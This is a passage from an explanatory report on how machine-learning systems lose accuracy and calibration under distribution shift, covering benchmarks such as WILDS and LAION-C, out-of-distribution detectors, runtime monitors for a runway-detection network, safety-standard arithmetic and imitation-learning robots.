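| Classify land use from satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Recognise toxic comments | Average, then worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Complete program code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

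The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for the animals, which are scores out of 100 that weight rare and common species equally.

Performance can fall like this because the new data is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, for example, and dense wheat is harder to count whatever the training data. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model that also had examples from the new countries, and tested both models on pictures from there. The wheat and satellite rows use this comparison, so their gaps of 13.7 and 16.3 points measure how much worse the first model did because it lacked those examples. The hospital row compares old hospitals with a new one, so its gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

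Koh and colleagues chose data sets that showed large falls in performance. They left out several real shifts they had tried that caused no appreciable fall, including object recognition for driverless cars in different locations. The table is therefore good evidence that a change of place can greatly reduce performance, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The hospital gap persists when researchers repeat the standard method. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the usual network again, and it scored 96.8 percent at the training hospitals but 78.7 and 67.3 percent at two others. That network is old, though, and hospitals had better options in 2026. Newer models start from much broader training. CLIP, for instance, learned from pictures and captions on the web. According to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*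 (2026), CLIP does poorly on the animal and satellite tasks until engineers train it further on examples from those tasks. This extra training helps substantially, but one established method still improved results more in familiar conditions than in new ones.

Small samples complicate these comparisons. Some camera locations in the animal data have only a handful of pictures, and with five pictures, one mistake changes a location's score by 20 points. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) therefore averages only over locations with at least 50 pictures.

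### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues could predict a model's score on the new ImageNet pictures from its score on the old ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 80 percent on the old pictures should score about 68.6 percent on the new ones, and each extra point on the old set goes with slightly more than one extra point on the new set.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to check whether other shifts follow such lines. They first stretched both accuracy scales near 0 and 100 percent, since a straight line in plain percentages would give the weakest models scores below zero. A line then accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4 percent in the satellite task. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, methods older than deep learning lay on the same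 line as neural networks. Longer training, or more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it. Ben-David's inequality does not predict this regularity, because it only sets an upper limit on the new error.

*Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model's accuracy in new conditions exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy in familiar ones. Suppose two teams start with models that score 75 percent on the old ImageNet pictures and 63 on the new, as the formula predicts. One team raises its scores to 80 and 68.6. Its model is better on both sets but still on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. The other team stays at 75 on the old pictures and reaches 68 on the new, about five points above the line. Either model might suit a customer who cares only about the new pictures, but the second team's method would be more useful to a researcher looking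 for a remedy for distribution shift.

Large models often lose less accuracy under a shift, and much of this advantage comes from their higher accuracy on familiar data. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes pictures in gradual steps, found smaller losses in the larger versions of an image network called DeiT3. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy on familiar pictures, the correlation between size and accuracy on the altered ones was −0.358, so size gave no protection beyond the larger versions' better general accuracy.

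Accuracy on familiar data can also fail to predict accuracy elsewhere at all. In the tumour data, models that were right about 95 percent of the time at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent at a new one. Half of the samples there contain tumours, so 50 percent is no better than chance. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the models that do best on familiar data can even do worst elsewhere. This can happen when some training labels are wrong, the models memorise those labels, and the inputs contain features irrelevant to the task.

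Even if a line closely fits models' scores on old and new test images, it is of limited use for choosing between two similar models. Recht and colleagues fitted their line to models whose accuracy on the old images ranged from 21 to 83 percent. D'Amour and colleagues compared fifty ResNets with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, and those scores did not reliably predict accuracy on pixelated images.

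### Robust, or familiar with the test

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures do far better on ImageNet-C than those trained on ImageNet alone. They may have learned to recognise objects even when the picture is damaged. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, so they may just have trained on pictures like those in the test.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large web collection often used for training, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. They then built a new test from six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, one redraws it in bent vertical lines, one shifts strips of it sideways and separates the colours, and one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The other two cover the picture with geometric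 shapes or with small patches of other pictures ("stickers"). On a standard measure of how much picture collections differ, the new test scored about 70 against LAION, and ImageNet-C scored about 40.

The team tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose an icon. Each distortion came in five strengths, and the table gives average accuracy in percent.

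| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best model overall (EVA-G) | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Shifted strips | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
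| All six | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

The ResNet-50 in this table was trained only on ImageNet, and the gap between it and EVA-G is hard to attribute to familiarity with the distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, and that the old finding of human superiority no longer holds. The evidence supports them on this task, but EVA-G's overall lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, people and EVA-G are fairly close, and the best person beats EVA-G on each one.

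Part of that lead may come from shortcuts. The stickers cover between 66 and 92 percent of the object, depending on their strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes guess from the bits of background still visible. The pictures under the distortions also come from ImageNet, on which most of the large models had some training, so those models knew the kinds of scene even though the distortions were new. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the human figure in each row is based on only about six people.

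Familiarity with a distortion still makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on 336,000 pictures with these distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, but broad training on the web had not taught the network to use it.

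### Whether "brittle" is the right word

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) that people who call neural networks brittle overestimate them on familiar data, where they still fail far too often for safety-critical work. He also argued that the label underestimates networks on unfamiliar data, where their performance declines smoothly, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

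In one study, a researcher degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, each at ten strengths. These included three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening and blocking out parts of the picture. He tested five standard networks on the degraded pictures without retraining the networks. As Gaussian blur increased, accuracy fell almost linearly and then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small blocked patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area. Some networks were more robust to noise and others to changes in brightness.

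These curves show a gradual decline more clearly for some kinds of damage than for others, and Lohn reports that a few of the declines were sudden. An average over 1,000 pictures can also look smooth even when each answer changes abruptly. A network labels a given picture of a dog correctly up to some level of blur and wrongly beyond it, but the average falls gradually because different pictures fail at different levels. The average is useful for planning, but it does not help an operator who has to rely on one picture.

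How suddenly performance seems to fall also depends on the spacing of the steps. In the data of Li and colleagues, one large network scored 89, 72, 36, 14 and 15 percent over the five strengths of mosaic. With the brightness checkerboard, it scored 99.7, 98.4, 95.1, 90.7 and 56.6 percent. The last step increased the brightness change far more than the step before it, so the sudden drop may partly reflect the spacing.

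To compare networks with people on images, Lohn cites earlier work instead of testing people on his own pictures. People in that work did better than networks on most manipulations, though not always clearly. For speech, he takes his human figures from published tests of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. The system got 5.2 percent of words wrong on clear read speech, compared with 5.8 percent for people. The rates were 22.9 and 22.2 percent with Indian accents, and 21.6 and 11.8 percent with real background noise. Noise roughly quadrupled the system's error rate and doubled people's. Lohn calls the two declines comparable, which is fair for accents but overstates the similarity for noise. He also notes that the system's training data may have included similar accents and noise, so the tests may not have been fully outside its training distribution.

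Later evidence has strengthened his comparison with people, at least for distorted pictures, where the best models now match or beat them. The evidence fits his claim of a smooth decline less well when conditions change in kind rather than degree. Fog can thicken gradually, but a tissue sample comes from either a familiar hospital or a new one. The tumour detectors' error rate rose from about 7 to 30 percent when the hospital was new, and the robot arm tested by Emukpere and colleagues failed every time when familiar objects appeared in new places.

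### What a safety standard would require

Lohn's complaint about performance on familiar data is based on comparing it with the failure rates that industries accept in critical equipment. In aviation, these range from about one failure in a thousand hours, for the least critical systems that have a target, to one in a billion. For cars, they start at one in a million hours. Some of the standards warn against treating software faults as random breakdowns, so Lohn offers the figures only as a rough guide.

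Suppose a system classifies ten pictures a second and may fail once in a thousand hours, the most lenient of these targets. In that time it handles

10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36,000,000 pictures.

Making only one error in 36 million requires an accuracy of about 99.999997 percent. In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers were right on their first answer less than 90 percent of the time, and the highest figure in the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues is 90.1 percent. ImageNet requires fine distinctions among a thousand classes, so it seems harder than many real tasks. With only 16 broad classes, one of their networks got 99.8 percent of undistorted pictures right, but its error rate was still about 70,000 times too high.

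The calculation counts every wrong label as a failure, but most real designs tolerate some wrong labels. For example, a car could brake only after several pictures in a row show an obstacle, or check the camera against radar. If a classifier misses an obstacle in 1 percent of pictures, and the system fails only when five successive pictures are wrong, independent errors would cause a failure about once in 280,000 hours, which easily meets the lenient aviation target. But successive pictures show nearly the same scene, and fog affects all of them, so a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Lohn agrees that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently, but unfamiliar conditions are one of the things most likely to make them fail together.

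Testers also have to show that a system meets the target. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 4.97 percent. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

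By the same rule, supporting a claim of one failure per thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing. For one failure per million hours, it takes 3 million hours, or more than 340 years for one vehicle running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could do it in about four months, but every software change would raise the question of how much of the evidence still applied.

The limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and in the same proportions. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, a perfect record shows only that the failure rate in fog is probably below 10 percent. Suppose the rate is 10 percent in fog and 0.05 percent in clear air. If one day in a hundred is foggy, the overall failure rate is about 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of all failures happen in fog. If the system moves unchanged to a coast where one day in three is foggy, the overall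 rate rises to more than 3 percent.

Lohn therefore proposes grading conditions by how far they are from the training data, from "in-distribution" to "very far", and estimating how often each grade will occur and how often the system will fail in it. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, uses a similar division, with separate measures for familiar data, slightly altered data and data that a system should recognise as foreign. Such grades keep many easy trials from hiding a few bad ones, but somebody still has to think of the conditions in advance.

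Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence in a system. They also call for a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation. Engineers can try to gain that understanding of conventional braking software, because people wrote down each response and others can review it. A learned classifier's responses to new conditions come from the training data and the fitting procedure, and no designer decided on them beforehand.

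## Why systems stay confident when conditions change

Most learned classifiers give a probability with each label. These probabilities often stay high when conditions change, because training fits them only to familiar examples. Operators therefore can't count on a low probability to warn them when the labels become unreliable. Such a warning would be useful because testers can't list every condition a classifier will encounter.

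### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

probability of label k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose the road camera's network gives a picture scores of 8 for car, 2 for truck and 1 for military vehicle. The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 2,991, so "car" gets 2,981/2,991, or 99.7 percent. The formula uses only the scores, so any picture that produces these scores gets 99.7 percent for "car", whether it shows a car, a cow or an unmanned ground robot. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same result.

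Confidence can even rise as inputs become stranger. ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, so the top label's lead over the second grows in proportion to distance, unless the lines for their scores have the same slope. With two labels and a lead that grows by 1 per unit of distance, the leader's probability is 73 percent at a distance of 1, 88 percent at 2, 99.3 percent at 5 and 99.995 percent at 10. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in almost every direction the probability of some label approaches 100 percent.

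The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is limited, so the team also ran experiments. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, was 99.9 percent confident in one class. The median factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of these images.

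Those images came from a search for pictures that would produce high confidence, and ordinary unfamiliar pictures gave less extreme results. The network's average confidence was 95 percent on its own test pictures, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 83 percent on smoothed noise. The lower figures are still far above 10 percent, which is what the network should give each of its ten labels when it has no basis for choosing.

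Hein and colleagues then trained a network to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when it received noise. Average confidence fell to 10 percent on noise and 26 percent on house numbers, but stayed at 76 percent on everyday objects from classes outside the training set. Accuracy on familiar pictures did not fall. Not every learned model is highly confident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near one stored example, and the team proved that the network's probabilities become nearly equal far from all the stored examples.

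### Calibration in familiar and new conditions

A classifier is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of its predictions with 80 percent confidence are correct. Researchers measure this by grouping test predictions by confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. If half the predictions have 90 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy, and the other half have 60 percent confidence and 58 percent accuracy, the error is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points. For the Air Force recogniser, Simpson described a single gap of about 65 points. An inaccurate model can still have a low calibration error, since a model that is right half the time and always has 50 percent confidence has an error of zero.

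According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), early studies found image networks overconfident even on familiar data, and more so when the data shifted. Later work found better calibration in vision transformers, a newer design. Hekler and colleagues compared three older networks with three recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, on 95 sets of corrupted pictures and on two sets of new photographs.

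The recent networks were underconfident on familiar pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8 percent of the time with an error of 3.8 points. On ImageNetV2, calibration error rose by between 1.6 and 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by between 2.2 and 3.7 points for the recent ones.

Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a network is right 86 percent of the time with an average confidence of 77 percent, and a shift lowers these figures to 75 and 72. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, although the network now makes many more mistakes. But the recent networks' confidence also followed their falling accuracy more closely than the older networks' confidence did.

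Engineers often correct calibration after training by *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by one constant before the softmax. Dividing scores of 8, 2 and 1 by 4 lowers the top probability from 99.7 to 72 percent without changing which label wins. Engineers choose the constant that best matches confidence to accuracy on familiar held-back data. For ConvNeXt, this reduced the calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. But at the two highest levels of picture corruption, every correction method that Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA worse calibrated than no correction. Temperature scaling raises the confidence of an underconfident network, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset its lower accuracy on corrupted pictures.

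Results from 2026 still show large calibration errors in unfamiliar conditions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55 points when uncorrected ImageNet models had to label sketches, though its own method often brought them below 15. For classifiers of satellite pictures under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling left the error at about 40 points and that combining several models helped only partly. Replacing the usual final step with a Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence. The pattern was different for medical images. In four such data sets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or recent. A hospital therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its record on web photographs.

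### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector instead of trusting the stated probability. The detector computes a number for each input and flags the input when the number crosses a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the main kinds of detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. One of their measures is how often a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

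The simplest detector raises an alarm when the maximum probability from the softmax is low. But the maximum can also be low because a familiar picture is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects the network has labels for, such as a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, and the network divides its probability among them. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared such photographs with pictures of new classes, these detectors rated the new picture as stranger only about 60 percent of the time. An unfamiliar picture can also get a high maximum. On pictures of striped textures, the detectors did no better than chance.

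The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)), and a low value triggers the alarm. Unlike the softmax, it keeps the overall level of the scores. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 give an energy score of 8.0, while −2, −8 and −9 give −2.0, although the softmax probabilities are identical. But the energy score still depends on scores that the network learned for telling its own classes apart. If a dog has some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the truck score is high and the alarm does not go off. Li, Lu and colleagues tested several score-based detectors, including maximum probability and energy, on 14 networks. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

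Other detectors measure *distance in feature space*. Just before computing its final scores, a network represents each picture as a list of numbers called features. A common detector finds the centre of each class in the training data and measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest centre, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. It fails when the network never learned the features that would set the new object apart. In one network, training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped. The detector rated dogs as stranger than familiar pictures 53.7 percent of the time.

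Irrelevant features can outweigh useful ones. Li, Lu and colleagues improved this kind of detector by more than ten points on average by measuring distance only along the most informative directions, but they needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on other sets.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and a detector can treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The fifty ResNets of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed much more on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs. But the models in an ensemble may share a shortcut and make the same mistake, and running them all multiplies the computation. Li, Lu and colleagues also object to the method in principle. As familiar data accumulate, the range of models that fit them narrows, so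 the models agree more, even about unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data the disagreement would vanish, even though unfamiliar things such as ground robots would still exist. In their illustration, which used a related method on the final layer of one network, detection got worse as the training set grew.

*Density models* learn, without labels, how probable each input is under the training distribution, and treat improbable inputs as unfamiliar. But whether an input came from another distribution also depends on how probable it is under that one. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are scattered equally widely around 2. An accurate density model gives −2 and 2 the same probability, so it treats them as equally unfamiliar, although −2 almost certainly belongs to the familiar group. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, would rank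 the numbers better, because its density falls steadily towards the right. Li, Lu and colleagues saw something similar in networks that model photographs of faces, where fitting the faces better did not reliably improve how well the networks detected other pictures.

Showing a network unfamiliar pictures during training helps if the unfamiliar pictures it sees later are similar. In one test, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain on a broad set of outside pictures improved most detection scores, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percent on altered pictures of familiar classes. Larger models and broader training data also improve detection, but slowly. A very large network trained on web data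 still produced overlapping descriptions of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and even a detector trained on both had an error rate of over 5 percent.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An operator usually wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show that. Suppose the road camera mislabels 3 percent of 1,000 familiar pictures and 20 percent of 1,000 foggy ones. A perfect fog detector would reject all the foggy pictures, which would catch 200 of the 230 errors but miss the other 30 and discard 800 correct answers.

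In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures by using the known origin of each test picture. They combined three familiar data sets with 27 unfamiliar ones and two kinds of network. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more when the pictures had been blurred, changed in brightness or deliberately tampered with. The share depends on how many familiar and unfamiliar pictures a test contains, but the detector misses the errors on familiar pictures in any mixture.

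It is also unclear when conditions become unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. Rejecting every brightened picture would discard mostly correct answers. They propose judging a detector by the wrong answers it stops, and found that this changed the ranking of six popular detectors. A detector that predicts errors has to be specific to one network, because another network will fail on different pictures.

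Some recent work looks for signs of error inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an output when the network's internal description of the image lacks the features that the output normally depends on. A picture of a runway can look valid and yield a confident estimate even when those features are missing from the internal description.

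### Why most alarms can be false

Rare events make alarms hard to trust. Imagine a detector that raises an alarm for 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and for 5 percent of familiar ones, and suppose that 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector raises an alarm for 95 of them.
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector raises an alarm for 495 of them.

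Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are for unfamiliar inputs. At ten pictures a second, the system would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent while still detecting the same 95 unfamiliar inputs. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 inputs without one are unfamiliar.

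The same detector is more useful once conditions have changed. If fog makes 90 percent of the pictures unfamiliar, more than 99 percent of the alarms are correct. A long run of alarms is therefore better evidence of a shift than a single alarm, although false alarms may also come in runs because successive pictures are so alike.

A test on aircraft landing shows how serious a problem false alarms can be in a less idealised case. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in computer-generated pictures and added three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approach path they had designed the system for. The second compared the picture's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with their ranges in the training data. The third checked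 whether the network's internal values were within the range typical of correct detections. The percentages in the table are of all 2,212 test pictures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Flight path | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

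Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected two in five pictures, and only 24 percent of those rejections were right. In simulated heavy fog, the monitor that checked picture properties caught nearly all the errors by rejecting 95 percent of the pictures, although the network was still right on 71 percent of them. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, and more advanced ones would presumably do better. They also counted a detection as correct only if it matched the runway closely. They conclude that monitors rejecting so many usable pictures are not ready for safety-critical systems.

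### Stated confidence and abstention in language models

A language model also uses a softmax, but to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but the model divides its probability between them. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. That percentage is also generated text, so researchers have to check it as they check a classifier's confidence, by comparing it with accuracy over many questions.

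Unlike the road camera's classifier, a language model can *abstain* by writing that it does not know. Whether it should depends on how serious a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is above 75 percent, since p − 3(1 − p) is positive only then. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 50, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest. The first has the higher accuracy, 60 percent to 45, but with the three-point penalty it scores −60 and the second scores 30.

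A rule for abstaining can also fail when conditions change, because engineers choose its threshold using familiar questions. Li, Lu and colleagues tested BART, an older language model that had been further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3 percent of familiar pairs. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar pairs, detectors based on BART's uncertainty also accepted more than 95 percent of the pairs in one unfamiliar collection and more than 92 percent in another. Not all of these acceptances were mistakes, since the first collection poses the same task and BART may have answered many of its pairs correctly.

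Stadelmann gives an example from a newer "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The model was told outright that a surgeon was a boy's father and was then asked who the surgeon was. It answered, without expressing doubt, that she was the boy's mother, and explained that the riddle relies on the assumption that surgeons are men. Many versions of the old riddle, in which the answer is the mother, appear on the web, so the model's training data probably included that answer many times. Stadelmann expects AI systems to present most results with similar confidence, and adds that commercial products often lack methods for producing better confidence estimates.

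Neither example shows how closely the confidence percentages given by models from 2025 and 2026 match their accuracy, or how often those models abstain when they should. To measure that, researchers need to record stated confidence, abstentions and errors on the same questions, in both familiar and altered forms. A rise in abstentions alone could mean that a model abstains on more of the questions it would have got wrong, or on more of those it could have answered correctly.

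### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do than carry on. A sorting machine can stop the belt, and a driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver if the driver has time to react. A car can also rely less on its camera and more on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

A backup sensor helps only if it still works in the conditions that impaired the camera. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out that the system also depends on fewer components when it switches to the backup, so it matters how often it switches. If a monitor rejected two pictures in five, as in the runway test, the system would often rely on the backup and could be little safer than the backup alone.

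Sometimes no safe fallback exists. Lohn's examples are a car without a steering wheel whose passenger is asleep, a military system that has lost communications, and a cyber defence system that must act faster than a person can. Stopping also has consequences, and the car may have to choose immediately between swerving and staying in its lane. Even if an alarm flags the camera's input as unreliable, the car still has to choose, and the outcome depends on how well its perception and control work in the unfamiliar conditions.

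## Robots and driverless cars when the scene changes

A robot's mistake changes what its camera records next, whereas the road camera's next picture is the same whether or not its software mislabels a truck. If a robot's arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left, its hand may be in a position that was rare in the training examples, which makes another mistake more likely. A robot can leave its training distribution in this way even if nothing else in the room has changed.

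### How small errors compound

Engineers train many robots by *imitation learning*. An expert, often a person steering the arm by remote control, performs a task many times, and a training procedure fits a *policy* to the recordings. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, each recorded moment is a labelled example, with the camera picture as the input and the expert's action as the label. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the assumption behind an ordinary held-out test, because a policy's actions influence its later inputs. They proved a limit on the damage:

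cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

T is the number of steps in the task, each step costs at most 1, and ε is the policy's error rate in situations the expert reached. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 50² = 2.5.

This figure comes from the worst case, in which the policy makes all its errors at the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 50 steps then means it chooses wrongly at that step in 5 percent of runs. If a wrong start takes the robot somewhere it has no examples for, and it does badly at all 50 steps, the average extra cost is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, a typical one spoils about half the steps, and the average extra cost is about 1.3. If the robot recovers at once from every mistake, the average is only 0.05. Doubling the length of the task raises the worst case to 10, but the instant-recovery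 case only to 0.1. The extra cost can't exceed T, the number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the limit there. At this error rate, the limit reaches the cap when a task is 1,000 steps long.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with the problem by collecting the expert's corrections in situations the policy itself reaches. Their procedure, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The engineers add these labeled situations to the old examples, train again and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods in two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros.

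If a policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can correct a mistake immediately, u is about 1, and the limit in the example falls from 2.5 to 0.05. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, as when an arm knocks a glass off the table, u can be as large as 50, and the limit is 2.5 again. For the same reason, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that asking an expert for corrections is no better than cloning in the worst case. The comparison also assumes that the policy can achieve an error rate of 0.001 in the situations it reaches itself, which are more varied than the expert's and may make that rate harder to achieve.

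### Changing the scene in the middle of a task

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, including those that failed when familiar objects appeared in new places, also learn from demonstrations. Engineers start with a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, add a part that outputs movements, and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best open models succeed in 93 to 98 percent of attempts. Two extensions, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, change conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting or the positions of objects before the robot starts.

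*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene after the robot had started. It ran each of 8,000 cases from the two extensions twice, with the same starting scene, instruction and random seed. The first run had no change. In the second, the arm repeated the same actions until its hand came near the object it had to reach, and then one thing changed for the rest of the run. Because the two runs were identical up to that moment, the difference in success between them measures the effect of the change.

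The team tested fourteen policies on eight kinds of change, with 1,000 cases each: the target object moved, its destination moved, the camera shifted, noise appeared in the picture, the lighting changed, the look of the scene changed, extra objects appeared, or an obstacle blocked the way. Eight of the policies were VLA models, five were "world-action models", which both choose movements and predict what will happen in the scene, and one was a hybrid.

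All fourteen did worse after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table gives results for six of them. The first two columns of figures are success rates in percent, and the others are changes in percentage points for each type of event.

| Policy | No change | After a change | Camera or picture noise | Target or destination moved | Lighting, look or clutter | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
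| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | −19.3 | −26.6 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| π0.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | −23.1 | −24.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | −13.3 | −39.8 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | −49.7 | −26.6 | −16.2 | −4.5 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −43.0 | −52.4 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −16.6 | −21.2 | −3.3 | −2.7 |

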